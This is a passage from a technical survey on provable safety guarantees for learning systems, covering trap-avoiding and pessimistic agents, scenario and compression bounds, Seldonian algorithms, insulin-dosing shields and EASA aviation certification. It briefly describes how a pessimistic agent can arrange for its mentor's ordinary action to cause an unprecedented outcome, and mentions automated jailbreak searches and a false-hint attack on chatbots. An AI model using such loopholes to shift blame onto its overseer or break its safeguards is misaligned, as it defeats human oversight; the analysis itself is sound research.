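In the mentor model above, survival is the only goal. An agent that also earns rewards may have to risk entering a trap, a state from which it can never recover its losses. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 in every round, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't guarantee a good result in both. Standard theory avoids the problem by assuming there are no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each episode.

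Kosoy instead lets the agent delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best long-term action with probability greater than some ε, but may otherwise choose badly. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behavior, and discards those that become too improbable. It takes an action on its own only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might have taken it. Since the advisor never enters traps, any such action is safe as long as the true hypothesis remains.

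This agent can become better than its advisor. Its average regret relative to the best possible policy approaches zero as it plans further ahead, and the share of delegated actions does too. The bound on its regret is proportional to

( N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + number of actions) · (1 − γ) )^(1/4)

multiplied by a factor for the cost of recoverable errors. Here γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds over which the agent plans. With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and two actions, this expression falls below 1 only if the agent plans over more than 8 × 10¹⁹ rounds. The analysis also requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

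*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the mentor approach to environments with traps and infinitely many states. Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and follow separate paths. If the agent enters a trap in the first round with probability q and the mentor never does, the regret over T rounds is about qT, so it can grow more slowly than T only if q approaches zero.

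The new result needs no new algorithm. The regret in total reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in the survival problem, measured as a sum instead of a product. The proof splits the difference in reward into two parts, one from the agent reaching worse states than the mentor and one from it taking worse actions in the states it reaches. If the agent's actions have nearly the same consequences as the mentor's would, their paths have similar distributions, and the first part stays small. The survival regret goes to zero as T grows, so the regret in total reward grows more slowly than T. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is not guaranteed to do better than its mentor.

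With ten-dimensional inputs, the factor in the bound on the share of questions now falls to 0.1 after 10²² rounds instead of 10⁴². Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must measure distances between states perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The distances must also reflect danger. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance between the two must be large. Guaranteeing this in advance requires already knowing a good deal about where the dangers lie.

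### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not need a distance. The agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models, which predict observations and rewards from the full history so far. At each step it takes the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. It asks a mentor for help when every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero, or when the mentor would do sufficiently better under models drawn from its current beliefs.

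If the set contains the true world, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks goes to zero. The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The agent never causes E for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the prior weight of a particular world-model. This model matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward. As long as E hasn't happened, the data fit this model exactly as well as the true one, so they can't rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account and assigns a worst-case value of zero to any policy that would cause E immediately. The last section but one described the same ambiguity as a danger, since training data can't distinguish a model that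 is always safe from one that is safe only until a condition changes. Here it makes the agent cautious.

The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but they need a lower limit on w to choose β for a given level of confidence. If the true world takes 100 bits to describe and E takes another 20, w is about 2⁻¹²⁰, and 99% confidence requires 1 − β to be below 10⁻³⁸. An agent this pessimistic considers a vast number of improbable disasters and might ask for help almost constantly. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the weight of the true world. They give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the agent is computable in practice only for very simple sets of models.

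The theorem also leaves open what happens when the mentor acts. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails with a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. The agent learns to favor heads, whatever the value of β. An observer will eventually become 99% certain that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. Together with the safety theorem, this implies that at high β, the toss that brings the observer to 99% certainty is almost always the mentor's. An agent can therefore create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor has an unprecedented result.

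### An argument from the difficulty of computing the bound

*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) applies mistake bounds to language models. It treats each safe response to a forbidden request as a model in a class, defined by the tokens it contains. The best possible mistake bound for producing safe responses is then the Littlestone dimension of this class. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved, under a common assumption in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate this dimension for every class. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a language model will make on such a request. They think this helps safety on balance, because attackers can't predict how to break the model either.

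The hardness result doesn't support these conclusions. It rules out a fast method that works for every class, but particular classes may be easy, and log₂ K is always a valid upper bound. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best learner makes on the worst sequence, not the number a given language model makes on a given request. An engineer can use a held-out test to estimate the failure rate on a stated distribution of requests without knowing the dimension.

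An attacker needs only one prompt that works. Spelda and Stritecky cite automated searches that find such prompts, some of which work on several language models. Their theorem also assumes the attacker has access to a table of which tokens occur in which safe response, so it is unclear what remains hidden from the attacker.

They don't measure the Littlestone dimension in their experiments. They asked chatbots a question about the difficulty of computing it, designated one 13-token sentence as the safe answer, and used the sentence's length as the mistake bound. But a class needs at least 8,192 different models to shatter a tree of depth 13, and a class containing only this answer has Littlestone dimension zero. In another trial, they added a false hint to the question, and the chatbot gave a wrong answer. They explain that this attack used knowledge of the safe answer, which their theorem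 assumes the attacker lacks, and they acknowledge that real attackers sometimes have it.

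## Guarantees for learned controllers and for learning under safety constraints

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions, such as how hard a car brakes. The agents in the previous section keep learning during use, but engineers usually choose a controller before it is used. If the situations it will meet are i.i.d., they can design it on a sample of them and bound how often it will break a safety limit in new ones.

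### The scenario approach

Suppose an automatic braking controller has ten adjustable numbers, and an engineer wants the gentlest braking that still stops the car at least a meter short of any obstacle. Speed, distance and road grip can combine in infinitely many ways, so she can't impose this limit on every combination. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) proposed drawing N combinations at random, called scenarios, and choosing the best setting x that meets the limit in all of them. The violation probability V(x) is the chance that x breaks the limit in a new random scenario. It equals the risk of x if breaking the limit counts as a loss of 1 and meeting it counts as 0.

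The original theory requires a convex problem. In particular, if two settings meet the limit in some scenario, every setting on the straight line between them must meet it too. A scenario is a support constraint if removing it would change the solution. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios the engineer draws. The solution therefore depends on only a few of the scenarios, and the rest serve almost as a test of that solution.

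Two years later Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

P( V(x) > ε ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

The two sides are equal for fully supported problems, which almost always have exactly d support constraints. For these problems, let F be the distribution of the violation probability when the engineer uses only d scenarios. Given m scenarios, a particular group of d supports the solution if the other m − d satisfy the solution computed from that group alone. This has probability (1 − α)^(m−d), averaged over values α drawn from F. Exactly one of the C(m, d) groups supports the solution, and each is equally likely to be that group, so the average must be 1/C(m, d) for every m. Only F(α) = α^d satisfies this, and integrating over α > ε gives the formula.

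Finding the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 points drawn at random from a distribution on the plane is a fully supported problem with three variables: the strip's slope, height and width. By the formula, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution with probability 1 − 10⁻⁵, whatever the distribution's density.

The right-hand side is also the probability of at most d − 1 failures in N tests of a system with failure rate ε. A controller with ten adjustable numbers therefore needs as many scenarios as a held-out test would need if the tested controller failed nine times. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 3,260 scenarios, compared with 1,375 error-free tests for a controller fixed in advance. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler rule that is always sufficient:

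N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/δ) + d)

In the example, this is 200 × (13.82 + 10), or 4,764 scenarios. Lowering δ to 10⁻¹² would add about 2,760. Each additional variable adds 200, so the rule gives about two billion scenarios for a controller with ten million weights, even if its design problem were convex.

Campi and colleagues applied the rule to a compensator, a controller that counteracts measured disturbances, for a system with four uncertain coefficients. With three variables, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, they needed 5,206 scenarios. The resulting design keeps the variance of the system's output below 1.16 for at least 99% of the possible systems. A compensator designed for the nominal coefficients removes the disturbance completely when those coefficients are right, but lets the variance exceed 1.16 for some other values.

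The 1% is measured under the distribution from which the designers drew their scenarios. Here they drew two parameters uniformly from a square, so the guarantee covers 99% of the square's area. If a factory's devices cluster in the remaining 1%, most of them could exceed the limit. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling distribution sometimes reflects how likely situations are and sometimes only how much importance the designer gives them, in which case ε is not a failure rate in use.

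### Non-convex problems and sample compression

Neural-network controllers lead to non-convex problems, where the number of variables no longer limits the number of support constraints. Suppose the engineer wants the smallest braking strength x ≥ 0, and scenario i rules out every strength from i − 1 up to, but not including, i. With N scenarios, the solution is x = N. Removing scenario i would lower it to i − 1, so all N scenarios are support constraints, even though the problem has only one variable. Only the range excluded by scenario N borders the solution. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) also warns that in non-convex problems, scenarios whose constraints the solution satisfies with a margin can still help determine it.

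The engineer can instead solve the problem first and then count the scenarios that determine the solution. This count may take a lot of computation. *Two-stage Robust Energy Storage Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2021) notes that the standard greedy search solves as many non-convex problems as there are scenarios. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) avoids the count with bounds that hold before the solution is known and don't depend explicitly on the number of variables.

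Describing a solution by its decisive scenarios is a case of sample compression. A compression function c selects a subset c(U) from every collection of examples U. It has the preference property if discarding any of the unselected examples leaves the selection unchanged. For such functions, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, bounded the probability that a new example would change the selection. If the solution meets the limit in every sampled scenario, this probability is at least as large as V(x). With k selected examples out of N, the bound is the value of ε that solves

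C(N, k) (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = (δ/N) Σ C(m, k) (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over m = k, …, N − 1

For 4,764 scenarios and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the violation probability is 0.57% if four scenarios determine the solution, 0.82% if ten do, and 6.0% if 200 do. If the engineer does not know a limit on this number, k, in advance, certifying 1% with k = 10 takes modestly more scenarios, about 3,890 instead of 3,260.

*Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) gives a short proof of the bound. If the selection has a probability above ε of changing, each further example leaves it unchanged with probability below 1 − ε, so a misleading selection becomes less likely to remain unchanged as the sample grows. The proof also uses the fact that, at each sample size below N, the probabilities of all misleading selections add up to at most 1. It assigns δ/N of the permitted failure probability to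 each of these N sample sizes, which produces the factor δ/N in the equation.

They also show that the bound is tight. In their example, the compression function sorts random numbers between 0 and 1 from smallest to largest and keeps them for as long as each lies below its own threshold. The thresholds are set just above the bound's values for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the function stops after k numbers, a new number changes the selection whenever it falls below the next threshold, and the probability of this is slightly higher than the bound. The bound therefore fails whenever the function stops before selecting all N numbers, which can be made to happen with probability as close to δ as one likes.

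This doesn't rule out a different bound that is lower for some values of k and higher for others. In the example, the function selects all N numbers with probability close to 1 − δ, and the bound is then 1, which is vacuous. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) proves that k/N plus a margin on the order of 1/√N is also a valid bound, for every k at once. The earlier margin can be larger by a factor on the order of √(ln N). The paper also shows that no valid bound of this form can be smaller than k/N when δ is below one half.

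Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm that Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti published in 2023, gives any training method the preference property. It trains on a small set of examples, adds the remaining example that the model handles worst, and retrains, repeating until the model meets the requirement on all the examples left over. If the pedestrian detector's training stopped after selecting 1,000 of 50,000 images, its error rate would be at most about 2.25% with 99% confidence. The bound would use all 50,000 images and would not depend on the number of weights. If training had to select 20,000 images, the bound would exceed 40%.

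### PAC-Bayes bounds for robots

In 2021 Anirudha Majumdar, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar applied PAC-Bayes bounds to robots that must work in places they weren't trained in. In their method, PAC-Bayes control, each example is a whole environment, such as a room with obstacles. The robot's policy is the model, and the loss measures how badly one complete run goes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bounds allow the steps within a run to depend on each other, as long as the environments are independent.

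Suppose an engineer tries 50 candidate policies in 1,000 simulated rooms, then chooses a distribution over them with an average collision rate of 5%. If the prior gave all 50 equal weight, the divergence is at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats. With δ = 0.01, the Langford–Seeger bound on the collision rate in new rooms is 9.2%. Majumdar and colleagues trained policies for obstacle avoidance and grasping by minimizing bounds of this type, and flew a small drone through obstacle courses. As with other PAC-Bayes certificates, the bound applies to the average over policies drawn from the posterior, and it covers real rooms only if the simulation represents them accurately.

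Treating a run as a single example ignores most of the information in it. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, count the effect of each step. They bound the discounted return, the total reward of a run in which a reward k steps later has weight γ^k. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and runs are long, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected return is at least the estimated return minus

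√( τ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)) / (T (1 − γ²)) )

where T is the number of runs. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the robot's state no longer reveals where it started.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. For a divergence of 100 nats, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the new bound subtracts 7.2 if the mixing time τ is 10 steps and 72 if it is 1,000. The ordinary bound, which treats each run as one example, subtracts about 23, so the new bound subtracts less here only if the mixing time is below roughly 100 steps. The new bound also improves on earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning, because its data requirement grows as 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

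Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into a training algorithm and tested it on four simulated walking and running robots. The certificates tightened during training, and the robots performed about as well as under the standard algorithm. But the mixing time is estimated from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades. If the estimate is too low, the certificate is tighter than is justified, so they recommend choosing a high estimate. They also distinguish their guarantee from one of obstacle avoidance, because it limits only how far the average return can fall below its estimate. A policy with a high average return may still occasionally cause a serious accident.

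### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed making safety limits part of the definition of a learning algorithm, in a paper called *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They named such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and a tolerated failure probability δ. Whatever the data distribution, the algorithm must satisfy

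P( g(returned model) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the draw of the data. The user can set several limits, each with its own δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It then uses the other part to compute an upper confidence limit for g. It returns the candidate if this limit is at most zero and "no solution found" otherwise, which always counts as acceptable. The guarantee comes entirely from this held-out test, so a user who keeps submitting new candidates until one passes must divide δ among the attempts or collect new data.

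The condition limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe model, not the share of returned models that are unsafe. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the algorithm with δ = 0.05 on a problem for which no candidate is safe. Up to about 50 of them could receive a model, and all of those models would be unsafe.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university, predicting their grade averages over the first three semesters from nine entrance-exam scores. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with average errors that differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms had to keep this difference below a small tolerance with 95% probability. They did so with slightly less accurate predictions, but returned no solution until they had enough data.

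The amount of data the safety test needs depends on how the confidence limit is calculated. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 points and the measured difference is zero. Prediction errors can range from −4 to 4, so Hoeffding's inequality requires about 449,000 students in the safety test, ten times as many as the whole dataset contains. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 and their averages are approximately normal, about 4,000 students are enough. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tested "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which use approximations such as Student's t-test. These are more practical, but their guarantees depend on how accurate the approximations are.

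Their other main experiment concerned insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. A common rule sets the dose before a meal to

carbohydrates / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

where CR and CF are personal settings. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates and a blood sugar of 180 mg/dL, a person with CR = 10, CF = 50 and a target of 120 would inject 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 units. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. In a simulator, the Seldonian algorithm looked for better settings under the condition that they must not make low blood sugar more common than the current ones, again with 95% probability. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm often proposed settings that did make it more common, while the Seldonian one rarely did.

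### Testing a new policy on old data

Trying out a candidate dosing policy on a patient would defeat the purpose of a safety test. The algorithm instead uses high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Thomas and two colleagues developed in 2015. It estimates the results of a new policy from data collected under an old one, which must have chosen its actions partly at random. Each recorded result gets the weight

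(probability of the recorded actions under the new policy) / (their probability under the old policy)

The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance. This method is importance weighting applied to actions instead of inputs, and a confidence limit on the average can be used as a safety test.

Suppose the old policy picked one of 20 dose settings at random each day, and the new policy always uses one particular setting. About 50 days in 1,000 match the new policy, and the rest get zero weight. If blood sugar never fell too low on those 50 days, then with 95% confidence it would fall too low on at most 5.8% of days under the new policy. If the old policy made a separate random choice at each of three meals, one day in 8,000 would match. This method can't evaluate a setting that the old policy never used.

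Researchers often cap very large weights. Zitouni and colleagues point out that a lower limit on a nonnegative return stays valid when weights are capped, because capping can only reduce the estimate. Capping the weights of harmful events, however, would make a policy look safer than it is. To estimate how often harm occurs, the engineer should instead cap weights when estimating how often harm is absent, then subtract the result from 1.

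### Limits that can be measured, patients who are representative

All these guarantees require someone to define the limit as a quantity measured in the data. A glucose sensor detects low blood sugar, but the records may not show that a patient stopped trusting the device and skipped meals. In the grade experiment, the average error could be zero for both men and women even if the errors were large for poor students of either sex.

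The sampled situations must also represent those in use. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested what happens when they don't, using simulated diabetes patients. It compared eight "safe" reinforcement learning algorithms, which maximize reward while keeping an expected total cost below a limit during training. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single patient for each combination of age group and type of diabetes, then evaluated it on other patients.

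Seven of the algorithms kept blood sugar within the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for 83% to 89% of the time on the training patients. On new patients the figure fell to between 74% and 78%, an average loss of about two and a half hours a day. For all seven, an index of clinical risk rose above 5, the limit Kwon and colleagues had set. The eighth algorithm controlled blood sugar poorly even in training, keeping it within the range 37% of the time, compared with 39% on new patients.

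Statistical theory did not guarantee a better result. The policy trained on only one patient, and adding more simulated days for that patient would not have covered the differences between patients, which matter here. If the engineer treats each patient as a scenario and the policy stays within its limits on nine new patients, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on at most 28% of the population. Showing with the same confidence that it fails on at most 1% would take about 300 randomly chosen patients without a failure.

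Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a separate program that checks the policy's proposed actions while it runs. A learned model, adjusted to the current patient's recent data, forecasts blood sugar up to two hours ahead for several possible actions. The shield makes an action less likely if its forecast rises too high or falls below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit. If blood sugar is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. The table shows how much time in the target range the shield added.

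| Patients | Average gain, eight algorithms (points) | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with insulin pump | 4.5 | −0.2 | 8.1 |
| Type 2, with insulin pump | 7.8 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| Type 2, without pump | 4.4 | 0.7 | 11.8 |

For type 2 patients with a pump, the best shielded policy reached 95%. Without a pump, blood sugar fluctuated more under three of the eight algorithms when the shield was on. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield, because its corrections overshot and set off further corrections. It sometimes did better than the predictive shield when the underlying policy was very poor, because the predictive shield only adjusts the probabilities of actions that the policy proposes.

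The shield's guarantee applies when the forecast for an action is too high by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α. The probability that the shield approves the action and low blood sugar follows is then also at most α. As with Seldonian algorithms, this guarantee doesn't limit the share of approved actions that are dangerous. The shield also leaves some probability of choosing actions it disfavors, and it suspends its forecasts while blood sugar is between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors in that range made it overreact.

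The value of α is unknown for a new patient. Kwon and colleagues measured an average forecast error of 2.8 mg/dL, but they used data from the same simulator that produced the training data. They warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and that the system needs testing on real clinical data before anyone uses it.

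## Generalization evidence in aviation and product-safety regulation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, explicitly asks developers for generalization bounds in its guidance on machine learning. The guidance covers uses from cockpit systems to air traffic control and maintenance.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

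To get aviation software certified, developers must trace its behavior to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*). In an ordinary program, a reviewer can trace the requirement "warn the crew below 500 feet" to the lines of code that implement it. A neural network that finds runways in camera images has no such lines for "recognize a runway in rain". Its code only multiplies and adds numbers, and that code can run correctly while the network mistakes a road for a runway.

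EASA proposes learning assurance, which examines the data, the training and the model's performance on new inputs. It developed the approach in two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software. The first, published in 2020, focused on generalization and used camera-based landing guidance as its example. The second, which ended in 2021, covered a system for spotting other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), the public version of the second study, describes the resulting W-shaped process. Traditional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and up again through tests. The W goes down and up twice because developers verify the model once after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware.

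| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | States what the component must do and under which conditions |
| Data management | Collects, labels and checks separate training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Chooses the architecture, training method and metrics, and states generalization bounds |
| Model training | Trains candidate models and selects one with the validation set |
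| Learning process verification | Evaluates the selected model on the test set |
| Model implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware |
| Inference model verification | Checks that the converted model still has the required properties |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirms that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly |

The second verification matters because a bound covers only the model it was computed for. If rounding the weights changes the output on 0.1% of inputs, the error rate can rise by up to 0.1 percentage points. That is negligible for a model with a 2% error rate, but not for one that should fail no more than once in a million inputs.

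### What EASA asks for

The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning (2024) sets numbered objectives. Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under LM-14, the applicant must later verify these bounds with the test set. In the paper's notation, a bound consists of a tolerance ε for the generalization gap and a confidence parameter δ. As one possible method the paper gives a VC bound,

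gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where d is the VC dimension and n the number of training examples. For a network with a VC dimension of 30 million, reducing this bound to 5 percentage points would take about 106 billion images. EASA draws a similar conclusion from the first Daedalean study, that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. It leaves room for sharper bounds, including those based on compression. In the meantime, it accepts bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity and come from a large separate test set. In practice, then, a developer can meet LM-04 with a held-out test.

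This makes LM-14 less useful than it sounds. A bound that allows a gap of 100 points passes the check whatever the test result. If the developer derived the bound from the test set, comparing it with that same set adds no evidence.

Another objective, LM-08, concerns whether the model's bias and variance are acceptable. The paper suggests measuring them by the mean and statistical variance of the training error, which is questionable. In learning theory, variance means how much the trained model changes from one training sample to another. A network that memorizes random labels has zero training error every time, so it would score perfectly on both measures. Its errors would show up on the test set, and LM-09 requires the developer to report test-set performance to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

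The paper warns that changing the data or the training settings after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set and require a new one. It also excludes systems that continue to learn in operation, including the online algorithms covered earlier.

### Which bounds worked on aviation problems

While it was preparing the second issue, EASA also managed a two-year research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. They studied three applications:

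- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of 10% wrong words
- detecting lightning strikes and dents on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%
- ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which a network replaces large lookup tables.

The third is an unusual case for learning theory because the tables are finite. A developer can check the network against every entry, so generalization matters only for inputs between the entries.

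Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* (2024) that some bounds gave precise limits on the generalization gap for moderately sized networks, but that the bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. The bounds also differed in how they behaved across architectures, so a conclusion based on one bound did not carry over to the others. They list misreading bounds among the common practical mistakes, since some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalization, as Jiang and colleagues had also found.

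Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Conformal prediction doesn't remove the main difficulty, because its standard guarantee also requires the data in use to resemble the calibration data. They also ask what 95% accuracy means if nobody knows how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. A damage detector, for example, might miss every dent near a window.

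### The operational design domain

EASA has the developer state a learned component's conditions of use rather than the probability distribution of everything an aircraft's camera will see, which nobody can write down. These conditions are the component's operational design domain (ODD), a set of parameters with permitted ranges, such as altitude, time of day, image brightness and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

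The data must be complete, meaning that they cover the operational design domain (ODD), and representative, meaning that the developer sampled them independently from the right distribution. The second condition is the i.i.d. assumption, which the developer has to demonstrate.

Completeness is hard to achieve when there are many parameters. EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into cells and counting the examples in each. Ten parameters with five ranges each give about 9.8 million cells, so 50,000 images would leave more than 99% of them empty. For representativeness, standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of altitude or brightness in the data with the expected one. EASA concedes that such parameters may describe images too shallowly, because no one can list all possible backgrounds. Galibert and colleagues tried a range of tools for assessing both properties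 and found that all gave imprecise information and needed rigorous expert analysis. The i.i.d. assumption therefore rests partly on expert judgment, and the bound's failure probability δ does not include the chance that the experts are wrong.

An ODD also specifies the range of operating conditions but not how often each condition occurs, so the error rate can change even if every flight stays within the ODD. Suppose a runway detector errs on 8% of images in poor visibility and 0.5% of the rest. If poor visibility makes up 5% of the test set, the measured error rate is about 0.9%, but the error rate is 4.25% at an airport where half the approaches are in poor visibility. As with other mixtures of known groups, the remedy is to set a separate error limit for each condition.

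The system must also recognize when it has left its operational design domain (ODD). EASA requires developers to specify ODD monitoring and detection of unfamiliar inputs, and Cima and colleagues describe checking that inputs fit the development distribution as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee. Checking altitude or brightness against a range is easy, but detecting an unfamiliar background requires another statistical method, which has its own errors.

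### How far the required rates lie beyond the data

EASA's certification guidance for large airplanes ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. The table combines these probabilities with the rule of three and the limits in the Concept Paper. The assurance level is the one developers normally assign to software whose error could cause such a failure.

| Severity of the failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Assurance level | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Learned components EASA will initially accept |
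|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion | None |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million | None |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 | Trained on labeled data |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 | Trained on labeled or unlabeled data |

Even the third row would take a single test unit 34 years of continuous operation. Butler and Finelli described the same problem for conventional software, and certification avoids it by relying on the rigor of the development process instead of assigning software a failure probability. A learned component makes errors often enough to measure, so the safety calculation has to include its error rate, and the rest of the system must compensate for its errors.

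A vision system can tolerate isolated errors by combining many images with a tracking filter. A camera that takes ten images per second produces 36,000 an hour, and a network with an error rate of 0.1% gets about 36 of them wrong. If errors were independent, five wrong images in a row would occur about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour. But successive images are nearly identical, and whatever hides a runway in one probably hides it in the next, so the 36 errors could be a single failure lasting 3.6 seconds.

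Another way is to add a monitor or a backup sensor. Suppose the network fails on one landing approach in 1,000 and a monitor catches 99% of these failures, leaving one undetected failure per 100,000 approaches. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1%, the engineer needs about 300 network failures, all of them caught. Collecting these takes about 300,000 approaches, as many as a direct test of the combined system would need. The design reduces testing only if she can assume that the two parts fail independently. She could then show a failure rate of 10⁻³ for the network and 10⁻² for the monitor in a total of about 3,300 failure-free trials. Independence is more plausible for a camera and a radio-based landing aid than for two networks trained on the same images.

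In the applications that the Concept Paper covers, the architecture also includes people. At Level 1, the AI system assists a person who makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2, the system may act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. The same arithmetic applies to pilots, because their contribution depends on how often they notice the network's errors, particularly in the conditions where it errs most.

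### Rules and standards still in preparation

EASA has not yet turned this guidance into general rules. It says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product when existing rules do not cover it. In November 2025 it published its first proposed AI regulations, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal, still to come, will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, where people supervise remotely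 or not at all.

The industry's own standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organizations that write technical standards for aviation, are jointly preparing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard on developing and certifying AI for aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives December 31, 2026 as the target. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

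### The EU AI Act and cars

The EU AI Act sets looser statistical requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or requires a generalization bound or a confidence level. A provider could declare 98% accuracy after one error in 50 tests or after 1,000 errors in 50,000. With 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 9.1% in the first case and at most 2.1% in the second. Unlike EASA's guidance, the Act allows systems to keep learning while in use, but providers must address the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. These requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but EU lawmakers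 must take them into account when they write the rules for those industries.

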